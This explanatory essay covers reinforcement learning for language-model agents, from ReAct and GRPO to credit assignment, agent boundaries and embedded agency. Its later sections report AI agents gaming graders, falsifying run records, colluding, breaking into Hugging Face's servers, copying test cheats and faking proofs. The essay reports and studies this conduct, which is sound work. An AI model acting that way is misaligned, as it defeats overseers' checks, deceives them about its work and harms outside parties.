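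Designers often combine turn-level and token-level descriptions. ArCHer, an early system from 2024, learned values for whole turns and used them to train the choice of tokens within each turn. Turn-PPO, also covered in Chenchen Zhang's survey, calculated its updates by turn. The Turn-PPO paper reports steadier training and better final scores than its token-level baselines on WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. This is decent evidence that the turn is a useful unit, at least for tasks of that size.

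### ReAct, a loop without reward training

A language model can act in such a loop without any reward training. The first widely used version was *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which put a few worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. Each example showed a person's thoughts, actions and observations on a similar task. The model then continued the pattern on a new task, and a simple harness carried out its actions.

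ReAct treats reasoning as a kind of action by enlarging the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context and so affects later actions. Before searching for a desk lamp in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, an agent might write that lamps are usually on desks or shelves.

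Yao and colleagues tested this on 134 unseen ALFWorld games and 500 WebShop instructions:

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% with the best of six prompts, 57% on average | 40% |
| Same examples without thoughts | 45% with the best prompt | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

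The ALFWorld imitation learner had trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, while ReAct had two examples in its prompt. The summary of *ReAct* describes these results as leads of 34 and 10 percentage points over "imitation and reinforcement learning methods". Only the WebShop comparison included reinforcement learning, where it had not raised the success rate above that of imitation alone. So ReAct beat one weak reward-trained agent, which tells us little about reward training in general. The result is better evidence of how much a model has already learned from human text. The method also worked with GPT-3, which scored 78.4% on ALFWorld and 35.8% on WebShop, according to figures that Yao and colleagues published with their code.

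It is less clear why the prompts worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. It reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an account of planning, but it matters less for the loop itself, which doesn't depend on those prompts. However, an agent that only follows examples has no way to improve when they fail. Yao and colleagues saw this on question-answering tasks, where the model sometimes kept repeating the same thought and action.

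### From REINFORCE to GRPO

To learn from reward, an agent must attempt the same task many times, and the standard software for this is older than language-model agents. OpenAI Gym, a toolkit from 2016, gave every environment the same two basic commands. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, keeps both commands, and today's training environments for language-model agents keep them in substance. Liu and colleagues' account of WebShop describes "step" with text going in and out. For a coding agent, "reset" can set up a fresh copy of a broken program, and "step" can run a command on it.

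The learning rule is older still. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. After an action a in situation s, followed by a return G, it changes the policy's weights θ by

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. The weights move in that direction if the return G is higher than the baseline b, and in the opposite direction, making the action less probable, if G is lower. The size of the step scales with the learning rate α and the difference between G and b.

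The rule needs no model of the environment. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. An agent can therefore learn to use a compiler without being able to predict what the compiler will do.

The baseline reduces noise, and it doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the action. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, only successes would change the weights. A baseline of 0.25 lets failures change them too.

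Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017 and used for OpenAI Five, improves on this in two ways. It limits how far the policy can move on one batch of experience. For each action, it computes the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one, and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that situation. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. Once its probability passes 0.12, the formula stops pushing it up.

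PPO has a critic, as the pole-balancer does. For language models, the critic is usually another large network that predicts the return from each token onward. Tokens in the same reply can then get different advantages, depending on whether the expected return rose or fell along the way.

Group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, removes the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Training on this task goes as follows:

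1. The current policy makes eight separate attempts from the same starting point.
2. The tests pass after two attempts and fail after six, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s.
3. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
4. Each attempt gets the advantage A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation. That is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for a success and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for a failure.
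5. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, and the update makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

The advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding, because two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the larger number:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
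|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the ratio and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The limit had no effect in DeepSeek's original run, because the ratio starts at exactly 1 for each new batch and DeepSeek made only one update per batch. Apart from the penalty and some rescaling, the update was Williams's 1992 rule, with the average reward of 64 sampled answers as its baseline.

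### Why the value function went

PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to memory use and computation. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the critic is also hard to train, because it must be accurate at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that researchers have no established best practice for turning a language model into a value function. DeepSeek used GRPO again for its general-purpose models, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, and many developers of reasoning models adopted it too.

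GRPO keeps one part of the value function, an estimate of the starting state's value under the current policy. That estimate is the mean reward of 0.25, and eight resets are enough to get a rough one. GRPO has no estimates for the states between the start and the end, so in the three-cell corridor it would give every step the same credit when the agent reached the exit.

This is often good enough for a short mathematical answer, because the prompt and the text so far contain nearly everything that matters, and the reply may depend on only a few decisions.

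### Forty turns and one number

Agents have longer episodes. In one setup that Zhang cites, agents repairing real software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. At that rate, a 40-turn attempt would take about 80,000 tokens, including the environment's output.

Suppose one of the two successful attempts spent its first 20 turns on the wrong file, found the bug at turn 22 and fixed it at turn 40. All 40 turns get +1.73, so the update reinforces the 20 wasted turns as strongly as the turn that found the bug. Suppose one of the failures made a sound diagnosis but deleted a necessary file at turn 3. The deletion and every sensible command after it get −0.58. The original formula also averages each attempt's contribution over its tokens, so a failure twice as long gets half the penalty per token.

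Shared credit can still reinforce the right moves on average, because good moves appear more often in successful attempts, but this takes many attempts. If half of all attempts begin by running the tests, and 30% of those succeed compared with 20% of the rest, the average advantage of running the tests first is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +0.12. The standard deviation of the individual advantages is about nine times as large. It would therefore take well over 300 attempts that begin this way for the average to be two standard errors above zero, and the same noise affects the estimate for every other choice in the 40 turns.

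Episode length alone does not determine how noisy the signal for each action becomes, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related. Zhang's survey makes this point, but only after estimating that 100 turns make the signal roughly a hundred times noisier than a single turn does. Experiments with RAGEN, a framework for training agents, give direct evidence of trouble when there is a single reward per episode. The agents could fall into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions whether or not they helped.

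Partial observability adds a different problem. An agent may search the wrong directory because it reasoned badly, because nothing it had seen pointed to the right one, or because looking there was a sensible way to find out what was there. The final reward is the same in all three cases, and Zhang finds that most current methods don't try to distinguish them.

### Bringing finer credit back

A critic would divide the successful attempt's +0.75 advantage over the mean among its turns. Suppose the estimated chance of success starts at 0.25, falls to 0.10 when the agent opens the wrong file at turn 3, rises to 0.60 when it finds the bug at turn 22, and reaches 1 when the tests pass at turn 40. The TD errors at those turns are −0.15, +0.50 and +0.40, which add up to 0.75. GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, would give the full 0.75 to each of the 40 turns, including the mistake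 at turn 3.

Researchers have therefore worked hard to approximate what the critic used to provide. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 31 deal wholly or partly with agents. Their reported gains come from different models, tasks and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

GiGPO, from 2025, keeps GRPO's comparisons but makes them at more points, by looking for states that recur across attempts. Suppose five of the eight attempts reach the same failing test with the files in the same condition. If three then open the file named in the error and two reinstall a package, GiGPO compares their later results to find which move was better at that point. GiGPO beat ordinary GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, which are small environments where agents often pass through the same room or page. In contrast, two attempts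 to repair a large program may never share a state after their first few edits.

Critics have also come back into use, in forms that take fewer resources to train. During training, SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent won't have, such as the correct answer, so the critic can judge the agent's turns more easily. AgentPRM learns the value of each turn from TD errors and reportedly needs about an eighth as much data as a method that reruns the environment from every step to see the outcome.

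*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a task into subtasks and keeps a short written note of its progress, so the model never has to read the full history. Its critics are extra outputs attached to the language model, much smaller than a second full-sized network, and they learn from individual steps with the TD rule. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 97% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, while Zhen and colleagues quote 65% for GPT-4 with ReAct prompting. The model first learned to imitate expert demonstrations, and after that stage it already did better than the earlier systems. The result therefore supports the whole system, including the subtasks and the notes, more than it supports critics in particular.

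Some methods assign credit using clues from the text itself. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) uses the syntax of shell commands, without an additional model. CARL updates only on the turns where the policy was most uncertain, on the theory that those were the real decisions, and matched full training with 72% fewer updates. This shortcut is reasonable, but it can skip turns where the policy was confident and wrong. According to *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), most methods for agents still do not distinguish reasoning tokens from action tokens.

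Other methods from 2026, such as HCAPO and C3, judge a finished attempt by having a language model read the record and estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given turn. This avoids running the environment again, but the estimate may be wrong, and sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

Zhang proves this with a small example, which can be restated with two download servers. Suppose an agent uses server A on half the days and server B on the others, choosing based on something the record omits, and every download succeeds. A may always work while B works only on the days the agent picks it, or B may always work while A works only on the days the agent picks it. The records would be identical, but A is the better choice in the first case and B in the second. No analysis of the text can determine even which choice deserves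 more credit.

The reliable test is to return to the moment of the choice and run both the original choice and the alternative enough times to average out chance. Gym's standard interface has no command for this, since "reset" goes back to the beginning, not to turn 22. A coding environment can often save a snapshot of its files and running programs and restore it later, but a live website usually can't.

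## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

Training methods such as GRPO adjust the probability of the words a model wrote, but not of the error messages it received. This requires a boundary between the agent and everything else. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment.

Anything the agent can't change arbitrarily counts as part of its environment. A robot's control program can choose any voltage for a motor, but it can't choose how the arm will respond, because a joint may stick or the load may be heavy. The motor, the arm and the sensors are therefore part of the environment, as are a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control. An agent may still understand its environment fully, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's Cube works and still fail to solve it.

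Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task. If an agent could set its reward to any number, it would have nothing left to learn. They keep the computation outside even when the agent knows exactly how its reward depends on its actions.

An agent's environment can include parts of its own body. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an animal's own nervous system produces its reward signals. He therefore distinguishes the external environment, which is the world around the animal, from the internal environment, which is everything inside the animal except the component that learns from reward. For example, drinking water can produce a reward signal when the animal is thirsty, so the signal depends on both environments. The learning component receives this signal but can't choose it.

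An agent that cannot set its reward at will may still be able to affect the machinery that computes it, as addictive drugs affect the brain's reward system. Designers of game-playing agents could mostly ignore this possibility, because an agent that could only move a joystick had no obvious way to reach the code that kept the score.

The boundary between agent and environment also depends on what we choose to call an action. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, the turning force on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. Each choice puts the boundary in a different place, and Sutton and Barto think the right place depends on the purpose. A designer sets the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards.

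### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The strictest version of this separation is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that could learn to do well in any environment a computer could simulate. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes the agent's perceptions on the other. Each perception contains an observation and a reward. Everything else the agent uses is on tapes the environment cannot access.

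AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could have produced its perceptions so far, given its actions. Each program q counts for 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, ℓ(q):

ξ(x₁…xₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q that output x₁…xₖ when given a₁…aₖ

If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the history, the shorter one gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. AIXI then picks the action that leads to the most reward on average up to the end of its life at step m, assuming that it will also choose well at every later step:

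aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{xₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) ξ(xₖ…xₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ)

AIXI's state is the complete history, so no state ever occurs twice and it doesn't need the Markov property. No computer could carry out the calculation, so AIXI isn't a design for a working system.

A real agent runs on a computer inside the world it acts on. Someone can unplug it, edit its memory or replace its code. None of this can happen in a model where the agent and its environment are two machines joined only by tapes. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be reached by anything in the game.

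Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent that doesn't recognize that its memory or hardware can change may behave very riskily. They removed the separation in two steps. In the first version, the agent proposes its own next program, but the environment decides which program it actually gets. This already rules out a best agent for all environments, because for any given agent there is an environment that always pays that agent 0 and every other agent 1. In the second version, the environment also does the agent's computing. If πₜ is the agent's entire contents at time t, the value of a history becomes

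V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ is the environment's rule for what happens next, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The formula has no separate terms for actions or observations. The designer chooses the initial program π₁, up to a length limit, and the environment determines everything after that. Orseau and Ring imagine a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells that must keep a certain pattern, its "heart", intact. It may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may blur or vanish.

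Researchers call this problem embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant survey its difficulties in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of its world, because the model has to fit inside that world. It also has to reason about itself as a physical thing whose parts can change and may work against each other.

Attempts to repair AIXI have only partly succeeded, so the objection to it still stands. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most obvious repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its perceptions. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns an environment that copies its last action back to it, though nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose those sequences itself. A small mathematical correction lets it learn any environment that involves no chance. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version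 in which the agent can reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself, but that version still assumes unlimited computing power.

### A standard model of environments, but none of agents

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues more broadly that the field studies environments at the expense of agents. It calls this habit the "environment spotlight", the first of its three dogmas. According to the paper, researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its relatives, but no clear equivalent for an agent. Q-learning is not an equivalent because it is one method an agent might use, whereas an MDP describes a whole family of problems. One result, it argues, is that the field has no general way to study questions such as where an agent's boundary lies.

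This seems true of the textbook's mathematics, where the definition of a policy doesn't include memory, computing time or what the agent is made of. The omission caused few problems while the agent was a single network connected to a joystick.

A follow-up paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), argues that the question may have no single answer. It starts from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. It argues that whether something meets each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer, and it calls the set of choices a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss these goals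 as trivial.

Abel and colleagues' best evidence concerns the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose an agent uses a neural network to process what it sees. We can count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, in which case the earlier layers become part of the environment, like a pair of glasses. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that the optimal policy can depend on which choice we make. The rest of Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, as they say, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument doesn't imply that every frame is equally good. Someone who wants to improve a network's early layers, for example, has a good reason to count them as part of the agent.

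### One coding agent, several boundaries

A coding agent has far more parts than a pole-balancer. Suppose a model is repairing a large program. Besides its harness and tools, it has a notes file and can hand smaller jobs to sub-agents, which are further copies of the model with contexts of their own. Sutton and Barto's rule sorts these parts as follows:

| Part | Can the model change it at will while it works? | Place under the rule |
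|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Inside, because they do the choosing |
| Context | It adds its own words, while the harness adds the rest and may delete some | Outside, as the agent's input |
| Harness | Usually not | Outside |
| Notes file | Yes, if nobody else edits it | Unclear |
| Tools | It can call them but can't choose the results | Outside |
| Sub-agents | It writes their instructions but not their answers | Outside |

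Two rows, the weights and the notes file, are hard to classify. The model can't change its weights while it works, so a literal reading of the rule would put them outside and leave almost nothing inside. It is more sensible to apply the rule only to the things an agent acts on, and the weights do the acting. The agent can change its notes file, but that doesn't settle where the file belongs. The rule puts whatever the agent can't change at will outside, but it doesn't put everything the agent can change inside. Abel, Barreto and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may be an object or an extension of the arm, depending on what the person holding it is doing. A notes file that the agent consults at every turn is closer to an extension of its memory.

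The boundary determines what counts as the policy. For the model alone, the policy is π(a | c), the probability of writing a when the context is c. The harness builds that context from the full history Hₜ by some rule h, so the policy of model and harness together is

π_system(a | Hₜ) = π(a | h(Hₜ))

Changing h changes this policy even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the harness keeps only the last ten turns, and the model read an important file at turn 2. By turn 13 the file is no longer in the context, and the model may make a mistake as a result. If the harness is part of the environment, the model acted reasonably on limited information, but if it is part of the agent, the agent forgot the file. If the agent also includes the sub-agents, everything the team does before it hands over its repair counts as one action.

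For training, the model alone is usually the right thing to call the agent, because the update changes only the weights. But users work with the model and harness together, and most benchmarks test them together. Changing the harness can affect performance a lot. An early example came from the ReAct experiments, where the same model did much better once its prompt included examples of thoughts. In February 2026 LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, reported that its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had risen from 52.8% to 66.5%. The developers kept the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and changed only the harness, including its instructions, its tools and a reminder to check the work before finishing.

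That is a gain of 13.7 percentage points with no change to the model's weights. Some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks, since the developers had studied the agent's failures on the same benchmark. Even so, a score from one harness is weak evidence of how the model would do in another, and two models tested in different harnesses may score differently only because of the harnesses.

### When agents went after the grader

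In Sutton and Barto's account, an agent can't arbitrarily control how its reward is computed. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI spent days trying to get round that limit. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness the agent had to use didn't allow a break-in.

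OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

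Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit it right away because they had concluded, from the benchmark's published description, that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they began several joint projects to get past this check. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to falsify the records of their own runs or interfere with the grading. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left sometimes gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group.

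The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects. About 700 agents took part and gained access to its servers. METR found that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents.

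The agents were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. As METR understands it, they could have passed with the flags they had on the first night. By July 13, where METR's inquiry stopped, they still had no general way to fool the imagined check. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained falsified tool results, and all those the investigators saw were small tests.

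METR found no agent that could set its score at will, so in a narrow sense Sutton and Barto's boundary held. But the boundary was supposed to define the task, and many of these agents had made it their task to find out about the scorer and influence it. A scorer is a program running on a computer, and agents that can use computers can try to reach it. Keeping it out of reach takes security work, not just a diagram that separates the agent from its environment.

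These were test runs, so the score was used to grade the agents, not to update their weights. METR did not investigate whether earlier training had made the agents care about scores. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the records, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI also reports that agents compromised more of its own systems after July 13, and METR cannot rule out that the agents altered their records then.

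We can't tell from the incident how much the agents influenced each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined the attack. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Those agents may therefore have needed little persuasion.

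### When the environment contains other agents

The basic MDP has one agent, and everyone else is part of the environment. This works as long as the others behave in a fixed way. If another agent chooses its action b by a policy πₜ that changes over time, the first agent faces the rule

pₜ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πₜ(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. If the second robot gives way nine times in ten, the first succeeds 90% of the time by driving ahead. If the second then learns to drive ahead as well, the first robot's success rate falls, although the corridor hasn't changed. What the first robot had learned about its environment is now out of date.

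AIXI has a related problem. It considers every environment in a certain computability class, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than anything in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among those it considers.

Language-model agents can influence each other without any change to their weights, because one agent's output can enter another's context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. About 16,000 of them used gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer and so failed every correct solution. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told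 the agent to stop and report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the answer it expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that most of the increase came from a single sentence, given only to the teams, saying that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

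Once the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In that experiment the cheats came from the agents themselves, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. Vaid therefore ran further experiments that planted a cheat in the record, or changed one detail of the set-up at a time:

| What changed | Cheating before or without it | Cheating with it |
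|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| The same, gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a fresh agent took over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the tendency to cheat carried over to a new problem when the conversation continued, but largely disappeared when a fresh agent received only the notes. The weights were identical in both cases, so the tendency carried over mostly through the context, which the textbook rule places outside the agent.

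There are two plausible reasons why the agents copied. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, and it also shows how to do it. The audit result supports the first reason, since the code in the record stayed the same and only its status changed. But permission can't fully explain the copying, because when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

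Vaid also connected agents in 12 networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents cheated after the same number of rounds. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

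Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the results don't settle which company's models are safer in teams. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

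Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a weakness in the proof checker that let it pass off an unproved statement as proved, and it saved the discovery in its own memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. They found the fraudulent proofs there, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

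## Does an agent have to learn from scratch by trial and error?

An agent that can fool a proof checker must already know a good deal about proofs and software. Classical agents started with no such knowledge. The pole-balancer's weights started at zero, and DQN's started at random values.

Researchers had good reasons to train agents from scratch. If an agent begins with nothing, whatever it can do at the end must come from the learning rule and its own experience, which is usually what they wanted to test. They also had little else to start from, since nobody knew how to put what people know about ladders and doors into a network whose outputs were joystick positions.

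The drawback is that the first reward can take a very long time to arrive. Suppose a task consists of 20 two-way choices, and the agent gets a reward only at the end, if every choice was right. Random guessing succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. If the environment graded each choice as the agent made it, the agent could learn the whole sequence with at most 20 mistakes.

A prior doesn't have to be very good to help. A pretrained model that gets each choice right 71% of the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often as guessing. Even so, training would be slow. With GRPO in groups of eight attempts, only about 0.8% of groups (1 − 0.999⁸) would contain a success. The model would learn nothing from the rest, because every attempt in them fails.

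| Right at each choice | Success at the whole task | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 131,000 |
| 71% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 125 |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |

An agent that writes text has far more than two options at each step. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10²³ possible five-token commands, so a network with random weights would almost never write a useful one.

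### Yao's case for priors

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025), who led the ReAct paper, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, and argues that the field ranked their importance backwards. Researchers spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then worked on environments such as Universe, but its agents' skills still didn't transfer from one domain to another. Yao thinks the agents lacked the right priors, which eventually came from language pretraining, not from reinforcement learning.

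A language prior alone was not enough, as Yao had found with CALM, an agent built on the early language model GPT-2 to play text games. CALM needed millions of training steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't carry over to new ones. Yao's explanation is that CALM, unlike people, couldn't think before it acted.

In classical theory, adding thoughts to an agent's list of possible actions should make it do worse. Suppose one of two boxes contains $1 million. A random pick is worth $500,000 on average, but with an unlimited number of empty boxes added, a random pick is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, because a thought doesn't itself win any money. But a model that has learned from human text doesn't choose its thoughts at random. In a dungeon game, for example, if it writes that the dungeon is dangerous and it has no weapon, it becomes more likely to search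 the locked chest.

Yao presents this as an intuition and admits to not fully understanding why it works. The historical argument also lacks an experiment that varies only the prior. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

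Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, the results roughly followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate after reward training with computation C. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves, and f(L) is the success rate at a fixed reference amount of computation, C_ref. Each tenfold increase in C adds g to R, and g grows with the number of parameters N and, more strongly, with the number of pretraining tokens T. So models that had seen more human games ended up better and also improved faster from reward. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and final success rate was between −0.93 and −0.99, depending on C, so models with a lower loss almost always had a higher final success rate.

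This supports Yao's point about priors, but trial and error still matters. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to spend on reward training rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when training on mathematical text, though they tested only a 1-billion-parameter model there.

A model that doesn't learn basic skills during pretraining may need a lot more training to learn them later. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in models with 8 billion parameters, the simplest reasoning that links two facts without writing out the steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. Fine-tuning a pretrained model to add such missing skills failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining.

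### Does human data narrow the search?

AlphaGo Zero's success seems to support learning from scratch, since it learned without human games and became stronger than its predecessor. Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, now want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Han, Pari and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025). Most text gives the results of thinking without the steps, so a model can learn to predict it from shallow patterns. They suspect that learning this way leaves the model in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve, and that later reward training can't get it out.

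In a test on a 9 × 9 Go board, an agent trained only on reward won every game against one trained to imitate the top 100 players. It then played agents that had learned first from the human games and then from reward, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The reward-only agent won 66% of games against the one with a mild penalty and 92% against the one with a strong penalty.

These results show that the penalty does harm, but not that the human games do. Han and colleagues concede that both kinds of agent could reach the same best policy with unlimited training and no penalty. But they argue that language models need the penalty because they otherwise drift into gibberish that scores well. This claim is too strong for tasks with verifiable rewards, where researchers often leave the penalty out.

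Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. When an agent plays itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces successes to learn from. An agent acting randomly on a software task might never succeed. Han and colleagues accept that training from scratch on ordinary language is infeasible, and propose starting with artificial tasks that use a tiny vocabulary and gradually enlarging it. Their own language experiments started from a pretrained model.

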